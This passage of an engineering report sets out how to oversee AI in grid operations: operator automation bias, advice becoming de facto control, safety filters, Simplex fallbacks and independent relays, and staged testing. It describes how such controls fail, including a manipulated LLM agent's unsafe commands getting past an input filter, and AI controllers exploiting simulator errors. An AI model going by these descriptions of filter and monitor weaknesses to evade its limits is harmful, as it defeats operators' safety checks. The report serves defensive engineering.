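CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means physical safety, so the warning does not cover an agent that summarises alarms or drafts a report.

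"Almost certainly" allows for exceptions, but the guidance gives no test for them. Its other recommendations suggest what a test might include. The owner would need to show that no established method could do the job, and to know how often the model misses a danger and how often it raises a false alarm. A conventional safeguard would also have to keep working if the model gave a wrong answer or none.

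The error rate is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100 uses, the owner needs about 300 realistic, independent tests with no failures. Language models have improved a great deal since CISA and its partners wrote their guidance in December 2025, which weakens the guidance's general point about reliability, but the owner cannot infer from this how often a particular model will fail on its own grid.

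The exception permits little in practice, because it requires a conventional safeguard, and with one in place the model no longer makes the final safety decision. The easiest case to defend is a model that can request a stop but cannot cancel one. For example, an agent that detects from the crew's messages that someone may still be working on a line could hold the switching order until a person checks. A false alarm would delay the work by some minutes, and if the agent missed a real danger, the existing safety procedure would still apply. This does not work where stopping is itself dangerous, such as when it would cut power to a hospital.

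### Does human approval work?

CISA and its partners also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The human is a safeguard only if they notice when the AI is wrong.

There is very little direct evidence from power grids on how well operators detect an AI's mistakes. GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, is one of the first AI decision aids to enter a transmission control room, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). It is designed to leave the operator in full control, but that doesn't show how well operators detect its mistakes. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure this for grid operators in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, but their pilot had one participant. The method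 records how long the operator takes, how much the operator changes and which equipment limits remain violated, along with trust and mental workload.

The best controlled evidence comes from simulated process plants, mostly with students. In a series of experiments in Berlin, participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while handling other tasks. When something failed, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could check by opening the relevant readings, usually two to four. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two earlier studies in which 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of those who followed it had not checked the diagnosis properly. Few participants who looked at all the necessary readings made the mistake.

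The 75% figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, which had only 24 participants. Such percentages cannot be applied directly to a control room, but they illustrate how many errors an operator might miss. Suppose the battery AI issues one wrong setpoint in every 1,000, or about one every three and a half days, and an operator has to approve every setpoint. If the operator accepts 21% of the wrong setpoints, one gets through about every 17 days. At 75%, one gets through about every five days. Approval would help in both cases, but the owner could not rely on it to protect a transformer.

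Changing an AI from acting to advising does not by itself make people check it. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried them out once the participant agreed. All three improved performance and reduced workload, but participants relied too much on each of them.

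Other studies disagree about whether more automation makes the problem worse. In an experiment with pilots handling aircraft icing, wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. In another process-control study, participants checked more carefully when the aid would act unless they stopped it. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make the second result hard to interpret.

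*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found insufficient monitoring among experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not prevent it. The FirstEnergy operators who trusted their silent alarms in 2003, for example, were professionals. Experienced operators may still do better than students because they know their equipment and are accountable for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

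In Catalonia's criminal justice system, officials routinely see a computer's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with the estimate 96.8% of the time. Such high agreement is worrying because most of the prisoners the system flags as likely to reoffend do not.

### Alarm load and loss of manual skill

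AI can add to an operator's workload as well as reduce it. CISA warns that false alarms distract people and can lead them to make further errors. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar point about a constant stream of AI alerts and suggestions.

Prioritising alarms seems to help when there are many of them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested support tools in a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed results from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students. They compared 23 participants who had alarm prioritisation with 22 who did not. Error rates did not differ in two scenarios with few alarms, but in a third with a flood of alarms, the group with prioritisation had a significantly lower error rate (p = 0.034). This is moderate evidence, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups and chance alone would produce one or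 two results at that level.

In the alarm flood scenario, Amazu and colleagues report longer response times with prioritisation. They measured response time until the participant's last action before the temperature rose sharply, so a longer time may mean that the participant kept the plant under control for longer. Reaction time, measured to the moment when the participant switched the cooling control, did not differ significantly (p = 0.636).

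Neither result shows that it is safe to hide alarms from operators altogether, as Lingxi's filter does in Shenzhen.

Loss of manual skill is harder to measure. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. Laboratory studies like this one can show that people lose track of a process, but they can't show how years without practice affect an experienced dispatcher. CISA treats this loss as a risk and recommends that staff keep practising, including with alternative sources of information such as voltage readings and vibration sensors.

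The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has a stricter rule in its design standard, under which designers should automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement or awareness. The rule suits fault diagnosis, which operators must still be able to do when the AI is unavailable. It is too strict for the batteries, because no operator can stay closely involved in 288 setpoints a day.

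### How advice becomes control

An AI can have no write authority and still control equipment in practice. Suppose the battery AI only recommends setpoints, and an operator needs 90 seconds to check each one against the transformer's load and the forecast:

288 × 1.5 minutes = 432 minutes, or 7.2 hours a day

With four such sites, the checks would take 28.8 hours a day. An operator who also has other work will start to click "accept" after a glance. The AI is then in effect setting the batteries, although the organisation chart still assigns the decision to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that approval of each decision turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. When an agent takes many steps over a long task, a person cannot approve each one.

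A less obvious version occurs when the AI saves time by replacing a check, as with Lingxi's rapid review of switching orders. Unless a dispatcher repeats the review in full, which would eliminate the time saving, Lingxi's review is the effective check, no matter who signs the order.

A fast assistant can also give operators more time to check its recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that takes less than three seconds to recommend ways to relieve an overloaded grid. It checks each option against safety criteria, including the N-1 rule, and an operator confirms the choice. An operator with ten minutes to respond would then have nearly all of that time to judge the options. Whether operators use the time for this depends on what else is happening in the control room.

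An owner can find out whether its AI still only advises by comparing the time operators spend reviewing its proposals with the time a proper review takes, and by counting how often they reject one. The owner should also establish what happens when nobody responds. If a proposal goes ahead after a timeout, the AI has control whenever the operator is too busy to respond, which is often when the grid is in trouble.

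### Design choices that help

Human approval is most useful when reserved for decisions that are few, slow and consequential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layers of oversight that match the stakes. For the batteries, engineers would approve the cap, the operator would watch the transformer's load, and the AI would need specific permission only to exceed the cap. The operator would then handle perhaps one or two approvals a month instead of 288 a day, and each would deserve full attention.

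When approval does matter, a request that nobody answers should expire. The equipment then stays in its present state if that is safe and otherwise moves to a safe one, which for the batteries means that charging stops.

Checking should take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI's annotations corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. An AI's recommendation for a battery should therefore appear beside the transformer's measured load, its rating and the load a conventional program predicts after the change. An operator can then see at once that, for example, a predicted load of 36 MW exceeds a 30 MW rating.

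A written explanation from the AI is a weaker aid. CISA recommends that operators ask for one, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance. It cites other work in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. The paper also reports that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A dispatcher using the fault agent could record the fault's likely location before opening the agent's answer. This takes time, so it suits investigations better than emergencies.

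Operator training should include cases where the AI is wrong. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of over-reliance, a provision that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes as vague. Awareness may not be enough, though. Bahner and colleagues told some participants that an automated aid might fail and let others experience missed alarms during training. The second group later overlooked fewer problems but was no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis, which suggests that operators need to practise with the specific kinds of error they will have to catch. An owner can put false diagnoses into simulator exercises and count how many the operators reject.

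*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes keeping every alarm that an AI filters out and regularly sending a sample to a person. The idea comes from cyber-security and nobody has tested this design, but trying it in a control room would take little work. If Lingxi hides 700 signals a day, a 2% sample would send 14 to a reviewer, who should preferably not be the dispatcher on shift.

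Operators also need regular shifts or exercises with the AI switched off. These keep manual skills in use and show whether the remaining staff can still run the equipment in the time available. If they cannot, the owner should classify the AI as essential to operation, even if its official role is only to advise.

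## Building limits the AI cannot override

An operator who cannot review 288 setpoints a day can still rely on a cap that restricts them all, as long as the AI cannot change it. In this arrangement, called bounded autonomy, an AI system is free to act only within limits that it cannot change. The limits enclose its operating envelope, the range of conditions and commands within which the asset owner has shown the system to be acceptable. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the oversight measures the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

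### Why the limits belong outside the model

The simplest way to limit an AI is to include the limit in its instructions or training. A language model's prompt can include the transformer's rating. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, can lose points for every overload. Dai and colleagues object that prompts are not enforceable constraints and that penalties are not hard limits. The right penalty is also hard to choose. If it is too small, voltage violations persist, and if it is too large, the controller becomes overly cautious, according to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026).

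In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on experience with aircraft and other critical systems to recommend adding a guard when engineers cannot verify a component. A guard is a simpler, thoroughly checked component that tests the unverified component's outputs while the system runs. This works best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a profitable battery schedule is hard to find, but it is easy to check that 26 MW plus 10 MW exceeds a 30 MW limit.

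A guard is one of several layers, and each layer stops some errors that the layers before it let through.

| Layer | In the battery example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | The AI reaches the substation only through one gateway | A harmful command sent through the gateway |
| Narrow credentials | The AI's account can write only the battery setpoint | A harmful setpoint |
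| Permitted commands | Charge, discharge or stop | Charging at the evening peak |
| Limits on size and rate | At most 10 MW, rising by 1 MW a minute | A gradual climb to 36 MW |
| Safety filter | Reduces a 10 MW request to 3 MW | An overload, if the filter has the wrong rating |
| Fallback controller | Stops charging if the transformer gets too hot | Batteries that ignore the stop command |
| Independent protection | A relay disconnects the batteries | A failed relay or breaker |

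### Networks, credentials and permitted commands

CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI lasting access back in. They recommend one-way transfers to business networks through staging areas that staff can audit. An owner can apply this strictly to a forecaster or an advisory agent, for example with a data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction. A controller needs a return path, but it can be very narrow. For example, the battery gateway could accept one number every five minutes and reject everything else.

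More recent guidance from the US National Security Agency applies "zero trust" to OT. ExecutiveGov reports that this approach means continually verifying users, devices and communications, because an intruder may already be inside the network. The battery gateway would therefore check who sent each setpoint, even if it came from the company's own network.

The AI's account should have no access to the charging cap, the transformer's recorded rating or the filter's software. Otherwise the AI, or an intruder using its account, could raise the AI's limit. CISA also recommends logging the AI under a separate identity from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which commands it issued.

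A list of permitted commands prevents many errors, but a permitted command can still be unsafe at a particular moment. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested this on a simulated 14-node grid. The design gives a language-model agent four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load, or do nothing. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, and a separate program releases or refuses each command.

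In 500 trials, a random generator standing in for a manipulated language model proposed 421 unsafe commands. Checking that each command was on the list and correctly formed stopped none of them. A filter that searched the agent's input for signs of manipulation let 210 through. When the program simulated each command's effect on the grid first, it stopped all 421. That result assumes the simulation matched the grid exactly, an assumption Rafy relaxed in a later test.

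### Limits on size and rate of change

A limit on size alone allows abrupt reversals. If the batteries are discharging at 10 MW and the AI tells them to charge at 10 MW, the load on the transformer jumps from 16 MW to 36 MW. If battery power can change by only 1 MW a minute, the load takes 14 minutes to reach the transformer's 30 MW rating, which gives other safeguards and the operator time to respond.

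The rate limit should apply only to changes that add load. A command to stop charging should take effect at once, since slowing it down would prolong an overload. Some batteries earn money by correcting the grid's frequency within seconds, which a limit of 1 MW a minute would prevent. Their owner would need a higher limit for that service and would have to show separately that the transformer can tolerate it.

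### The safety filter

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each AI command and blocks or alters those outside the operating envelope. A common design sends the permitted command closest to the one the AI requested:

c = arg min ‖u − r‖, over all u in S(x)

Here r is the AI's request, x is the current state of the equipment, S(x) is the set of commands permitted in that state, and c is the command the filter sends. "Arg min" means the value of u that minimizes the distance ‖u − r‖. If the request is permitted, the minimum distance is zero and the filter passes the request unchanged.

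For the batteries, the filter can use the same subtraction as the conventional charging program, taking the district's demand and a 1 MW margin from the transformer's rating. On a typical evening, the cap is:

30 MW − 26 MW − 1 MW = 3 MW

The filter cuts a request for 10 MW to 3 MW and passes a request for 2 MW unchanged. At 3 a.m., when the district might draw 14 MW, the same calculation gives a limit of 15 MW. That is more than the batteries can use, so the filter has no effect.

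The margin has to cover errors and changes that the filter cannot detect. If the demand meter may be wrong by 0.3 MW and demand can rise by 0.6 MW in the five minutes before the next setpoint, the margin must be at least 0.9 MW, so 1 MW is just enough.

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a similar filter in a real home. It changes the commands for a battery and a car charger to the nearest values that keep the home's exchange with the grid within its connection limit. If the AI's request is extremely far from any feasible command, the system ignores it and switches to a simple rule that uses the home's own solar power first. The filter also recalculates the car's maximum charging power, because the simple rule could otherwise trip the main breaker.

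Replacing an unsafe command with the closest safe one makes sense for some requests but not others. A request for 10 MW of charging can be cut to 3 MW, but carrying out half a switching sequence may leave customers without supply, so it is usually better to block the whole switching request. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes designs that replace an unsafe command outright, either with a random safe command or with one chosen by a failsafe controller. A random safe command might be acceptable when training in a simulator, but it would be hard to justify to a control-room operator.

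### Two controllers on one transformer

A filter that works for one controller can fail when there are two. Suppose two companies each control half of the batteries, and each has its own filter. Both filters read a district demand of 26 MW, and both permit 3 MW:

26 MW + 3 MW + 3 MW = 32 MW, or 107% of the rating

Neither filter has made an arithmetic error. Each has allocated the same spare capacity without knowing about the other.

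A second problem appears at the next setpoint, when each filter measures 32 MW on the transformer, subtracts its own 3 MW and calculates that the district draws 29 MW. Both filters cut their caps to zero, and the load falls to 26 MW. Five minutes later both permit 3 MW again. The load on the transformer swings between 26 MW and 32 MW as long as both AIs keep trying to charge. Control engineers call this a limit cycle. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known side effects of safety filters, along with the possibility that the system settles at an unwanted resting point.

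The owner therefore has to allocate the 3 MW jointly. One way is to give each controller a fixed 1.5 MW. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) generalises this into contracts. Each component guarantees its own behaviour under stated assumptions about the others, and together these contracts imply the limit for the whole system. Fixed shares are simple, but they waste capacity whenever one company's batteries are full. A single filter that limits the sum of both requests would use all 3 MW, but both companies would then depend on it.

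The problem grows with the number of controllers. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) treats two related questions as open: how to make the safety conditions of separate local filters compatible, and how to keep the grid stable when the filters interact with different kinds of equipment. A virtual power plant that coordinates thousands of car chargers would face both questions.

### Control barrier functions

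The battery filter limits load, which changes as soon as the command does. A transformer's temperature changes more slowly, so a command that is harmless now can still lead to overheating. A control barrier function is a way to build a filter for quantities that change slowly.

The engineer first writes a function h(x) that is positive or zero when the equipment is safe and negative when it is not. If the transformer's limit is 120°C, a suitable function is h = 120 − T, where T is its temperature. The equipment's behaviour is written as dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, where F describes how the state changes by itself and G describes the effect of the command u. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, give the standard condition. In every state, at least one available command must satisfy

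∇h(x)ᵀ(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The condition lets the equipment approach its limit, but more and more slowly. If α(h) is 0.1h per minute, the permitted rise in temperature is:

- 2°C a minute at 100°C, where h is 20
- 0.5°C a minute at 115°C, where h is 5
- zero at 120°C

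Equipment that starts in the safe region stays there if every command satisfies the inequality. Of the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the AI's request. Finding that command is usually a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese apply the method to grid frequency after a sudden loss of generation. Their filter adjusts the output of inverters, the electronics that connect batteries and solar plants to the grid. The ideal version needs information from the whole grid, which would be impractical to collect in time. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese therefore use a local version that needs only the frequency at each inverter and how fast it is changing. They test this version in a detailed simulation of a 39-node grid.

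The local version gives a weaker guarantee. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese calculate how far frequency might go past its limit, depending on the filter's response time, changes in load and errors in the frequency estimate, rather than proving that it never does. They also analyse inverters that have no spare power. The inequality does not help if satisfying it takes more power than the equipment can deliver.

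### The Simplex architecture

A filter corrects the AI one command at a time, while the Simplex architecture takes control away from the AI when leaving it in control would be dangerous. Simplex has an advanced controller (here, the AI), a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The fallback controller does not need to perform as well as the AI, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex.

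*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls its wings and pulls up. This manoeuvre is useless for completing a mission, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback before the equipment reaches a limit, while the fallback can still keep it within that limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every limit now, and as recoverable if the fallback can keep the equipment within its limits from then on. Suppose the transformer's limit is 120°C, its temperature rises by up to 1°C a minute, and the fallback takes four minutes to stop the charging. At 118°C the transformer is within its limit, but it may reach 122°C before the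 charging stops. Its state is recoverable only up to 116°C. If the decision module checks every five minutes, it has to switch at 111°C, because the temperature could rise by 5°C before the next check.

Under the general rule in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022), the module hands control to the fallback if the AI's next command could make the equipment unsafe during the coming control period or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end. The researchers tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run separately from the main one. A neural network had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target, with a conventional controller as the fallback.

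In 100 runs, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the module switched about three control steps before the limit. Each step was 3.2 milliseconds, so the margin was roughly 9 milliseconds, too short for a human to intervene. A narrow margin also helps performance because the AI keeps control for longer. With the microgrid connected to the main grid, the normally working neural network reached the target voltage in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the conventional controller. The module never had to switch in those conditions.

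For the batteries, the fallback could be the conventional charging program or a command to stop charging. CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI control, including when the AI's performance falls too low. On other equipment, an abrupt stop can itself cause harm, so reverting safely takes preparation.

### Protection that works without the AI

The filter and the fallback both rely on software, measurements and communications, which can fail together. The last layer should therefore share as little as possible with the AI. A check that reads the same data as the AI cannot independently confirm that the data are right, as Xia (2026) argues in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*.

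For the batteries, the owner could install a relay with its own current sensor on the transformer and its own temperature probe. If the transformer stayed above 31 MW for several minutes, or got too hot, the relay would open the batteries' breaker. That would stop the charging and leave the district's power on, whereas the transformer's main protection would cut off the district. The owner should keep the relay's settings off the network, or at least out of reach of every account the AI can use.

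Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that two different components fail independently. Suppose the filter lets through one overload in 1,000 attempts and the relay misses one in 100. If these failures were independent, one attempt in 100,000 would cause an uncontrolled overload. But if an engineer copied the wrong transformer rating into both, both would miss the same overloads.

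### Functional-safety and controllability standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Its basic international standard for electronic and programmable systems, IEC 61508, predates modern machine learning. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two documents from 2024 that partly fill this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related functions, including the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The relay on the battery breaker is one such function. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability, which concerns whether people can observe the system, how control passes from the AI to a person or another system, how the AI reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers verify all this.

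TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements that an owner could claim to meet. ISO and the IEC have been developing a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements. TS 8200 is already a technical specification, and an owner can write parts of it into a contract, for example by requiring the supplier to demonstrate a transfer of control within a stated time. The transformer's cap and margin depend on the site, so neither TR 5469 nor TS 8200 can supply them.

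CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than OT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. This is a good reason to base the safety case on the filter and the relay, which engineers can assess with established methods.

### What experiments show

Recent experiments suggest that constraints reduce violations substantially, but often not to zero. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two AI controllers to schedule 54 generators on a simulated 118-node grid. The first learned only to reduce cost. The second, a constrained learner with no hard filter, also received penalties that adjusted automatically to the violations.

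| Test conditions | Line overload rate, cost only | Line overload rate, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 6% |
| Line ratings cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

The constrained controller also eliminated shortfalls in reserve generation, which the other controller had in 7% of normal tests. Its schedules cost £3.50 million a day, compared with £1.58 million for the other's. This difference overstates what safety costs, because some of the cheaper schedules overloaded lines and a real operator could not have used them. A conventional rule that starts the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits cost £2.89 million. An overload rate of 6% is still far too high for a live grid, and the results under stress are worse.

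Voltage results are similar. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a constrained controller that switched lines on a simulated grid reduced monthly voltage violation rates from 1.5–4.3% to below 0.5%. The baseline was taking no action, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement a conventional switching program would have achieved.

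Hard filters can do better when they have an accurate model. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter on a controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The filter cut limit violations from 23% of time steps to zero and left the performance score essentially unchanged. Adding a penalty instead left violations at 21.8% and lowered the average score from 88.5 to 54.4. The task is a standard laboratory exercise, much simpler than a grid. Across the wider set of tasks, how well the filter worked depended mainly on the accuracy of its predictions.

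Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a hard filter on a small simulated grid that had just lost a line. The controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 time steps without the filter and 158 with it, out of a possible 200. Peak line loading fell only from 121% to 114% of the rating, although the filter was supposed to reject any action that would take a line above 98%. A different controller, which chose among higher-level plans behind the same filter, lasted all 200 steps with a peak loading of 85%. These results fit the theory that a filter can reject bad actions but cannot make the AI propose good ones. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from 20 simulated episodes and a paper that still contains drafting notes.

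### When the model is wrong

A filter compares a prediction with a limit, and either can be wrong. When Rafy made the actual loads differ from the measured ones by up to 20%, the program accepted 5.63% of unsafe commands. Wrong line ratings were more serious, because errors in individual loads partly cancel out while overstated ratings all make the program too permissive. It accepted 10.24% of unsafe commands when the true ratings were 5% below the recorded ones, and 30.09% when they were 20% below.

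An error of 20% is plausible. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's neighbours rated the Sammis–Star line 27% lower than FirstEnergy did. In the battery example, a failed cooling fan might reduce the transformer's true rating to 27 MW. The filter would still allow 29 MW, or 107% of what the transformer can carry. Sending the fan's status to the filter helps. Larger margins also help, but they allow less charging.

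### When no safe command is left

The formula for the filter assumes that S(x) contains at least one command, but sometimes it does not. Suppose power is expensive at 5 p.m. and the AI discharges the batteries completely. Every command passes the filter, because discharging reduces the load on the transformer. At 7 p.m. a heatwave pushes the district's demand to 31 MW. The filter now calculates:

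30 MW − 31 MW − 1 MW = −2 MW

The batteries would have to discharge at 2 MW, and they are empty. The owner then has to disconnect customers or accept the overload.

The sequence of commands was unsafe even though each one was safe when the filter checked it. A filter that looks only one step ahead, like Malik's, can miss this. The owner could require the batteries to hold back 4 MWh, enough to discharge at 2 MW for two hours, until the evening peak has passed. This protects the recoverable region but gives up some revenue at 5 p.m. Working out such reserves for a whole grid is much harder, and *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* lists as an open question how to guarantee that a safe command exists within power and energy limits.

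### When people loosen the limits

People can still change the limits that the AI cannot, and they will often have a reason to. After an uneventful summer, someone may propose cutting the margin from 1 MW to 0.5 MW, which raises the evening cap to 3.5 MW. A year later, they may remove the margin entirely. Each change looks small and brings in revenue. But with no margin, an ordinary 0.6 MW rise in demand between two setpoints overloads the transformer.

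The uneventful summer is poor evidence for raising the cap, since it may show only that the filter worked. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports robotics experiments in which a controller trained behind a filter performed well while the filter was active and much worse without it. The controller had never needed to learn to avoid the danger itself. Before raising the cap, the owner should look at what the AI requested as well as what the batteries did. If the AI requested 10 MW on most evenings and the filter cut each request to 3 MW, the summer provides no evidence that the AI can be trusted with a higher cap.

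Temporary bypasses need the same care. An engineer who disables the filter to test a battery may forget to turn it back on, as the analyst in 2003 forgot to restart the regional coordinator's monitoring software. The bypass should therefore expire after an hour and charging should stop if nobody has restored the filter, so that protection does not depend on anyone remembering.

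## Testing before the AI touches live equipment

The limits on the batteries depend on numbers such as the filter's 1 MW margin and the four minutes the fallback controller needs to stop charging, which are only assumptions until someone tests them. CISA and its partners advise owners to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production. The AI should move to production equipment for further testing only after enough testing on those systems. For the batteries, this could mean five stages.

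| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Result that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Crashes, poor forecasts | How the grid would have responded to the AI | No crashes on a year of unseen data, and more profit than the conventional program |
| Simulation | Effects of the AI's own commands, including in rare conditions | Anything the model omits or gets wrong | No overload in any listed scenario |
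| Hardware in the loop | Delays, wrong units, failed handovers | Behaviour of the real transformer and staff | Every stop and handover finishes in the time allowed |
| Shadow mode | Problems with live data | Consequences of the AI's commands | An explanation for every request above the cap |
| Live trial at 2 MW | Response of real equipment and staff | Behaviour at 10 MW, and in conditions that did not occur | Measured loads stay within 1 MW of predictions |

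### Acceptance criteria

The asset owner should write down the pass criteria before seeing any results, because disappointing results are easy to excuse afterwards. Averages can hide serious problems. For example, *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* measures voltage violations as the share of nodes outside their limits. On a 118-node grid, a rate of 0.5% could mean that one node is outside its limits 59% of the time.

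An AI can also pass a test because the criterion is wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, when modern aircraft systems have caused accidents, the fault lay in their safety requirements, never in a failure to verify that the systems met them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. For the batteries, a test that checks only the transformer's load against its normal rating would miss overheating after a cooling fan fails. The test scenarios should therefore come from the worst credible consequences that the owner traced earlier.

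If developers change the AI after a failed test, the owner should repeat the stage with new cases. Otherwise the developers can keep adjusting the AI until it passes the old ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) generates fresh cases from a private random seed, so nobody can tune an AI to them in advance.

### Replay of past data

Replay runs the AI on stored measurements and prices as though they were arriving live. A year of data provides 105,120 five-minute intervals to test, so replay is an easy way to find crashes and poor forecasts. The data should come from a period the developers did not use for training, and should include only what staff knew at the time. If the AI receives a corrected price that was published the next day, it will perform better in replay than it would in live operation.

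Replaying recorded data works better for testing a load forecaster than a controller, because a forecast seldom changes the demand it predicts. If a controller would have charged the batteries at 3 a.m. but the real ones stayed idle that night, the recorded battery level no longer reflects the AI's choices, and every later decision is tested against the wrong level.

The record also contains only events that have happened, so an owner should plan for the AI to perform somewhat worse in the field than in tests. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, conclude that this decline is inevitable because a finite data set cannot cover every event in a physical environment. That conclusion is too strong, because a mild year can be easier than the test data.

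### Simulation in a digital twin

A simulation calculates how the grid responds to each command, so the AI's earlier decisions affect the conditions it faces later. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular installation that staff keep up to date with measurements from that installation. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids* describes digital twins as environments for both training and testing AI agents, and lists the move from simulation to real grids among the practical challenges. Using the same twin for both purposes can hide that challenge, because an AI may learn to exploit the twin's errors in training and then score well in tests that contain the same errors.

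The owner should therefore test the twin first, for example by feeding it last August's loads and weather and comparing its transformer temperatures with the recorded ones. If the twin underestimates the temperature by 8°C on hot evenings, an AI that heats the simulated transformer to 115°C would heat the real one to 123°C, above its 120°C limit.

Two checks can agree and both be wrong if they share an error. In one of Trashchenkov's tests, three AI agents had to locate a fault from indicators along a line. All three chose the correct section, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it contained an off-by-one error. Earlier checks had missed the error because the same function produced both the reference answers and the scores. Whoever tests the battery filter should likewise calculate the correct caps without using the filter's code.

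The same applies when an AI has its own simulator. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a language-model system that tries out its actions in an isolated copy of the grid and automatically reverses bad ones. This protection is useful, but testers need a different simulator to check whether the copy is wrong.

### Outages, extreme weather and bad data

Simulation is the safest place to create conditions that an owner would never create on purpose in a live substation.

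| Condition | Test for the batteries | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment outage | A neighbouring feeder fails and switching moves its 6 MW onto the transformer, for a total of 32 MW | The filter makes the batteries discharge at 3 MW |
| Extreme weather | Demand reaches 31 MW while a failed fan cuts the transformer's rating to 27 MW | The batteries discharge at 5 MW, or an alarm sounds if they cannot |
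| Missing data | The demand reading stays at 14 MW, its 3 a.m. value, into the evening | The filter detects the frozen reading and stops charging |
| False data | The meter reads 20 MW when demand is 26 MW | The relay disconnects the batteries |
| Delay | A setpoint arrives five minutes late | The battery gateway discards it |
| Lost connection | The link fails while the batteries are charging | The batteries stop charging on their own |

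The frozen reading is especially dangerous because the filter would calculate a cap of 15 MW and allow the full 10 MW of charging during the evening peak, which would load the transformer to 36 MW. The false reading would raise the cap to 9 MW and the load to 35 MW. It is harder to detect because it looks normal, and only a device with its own sensor could catch it.

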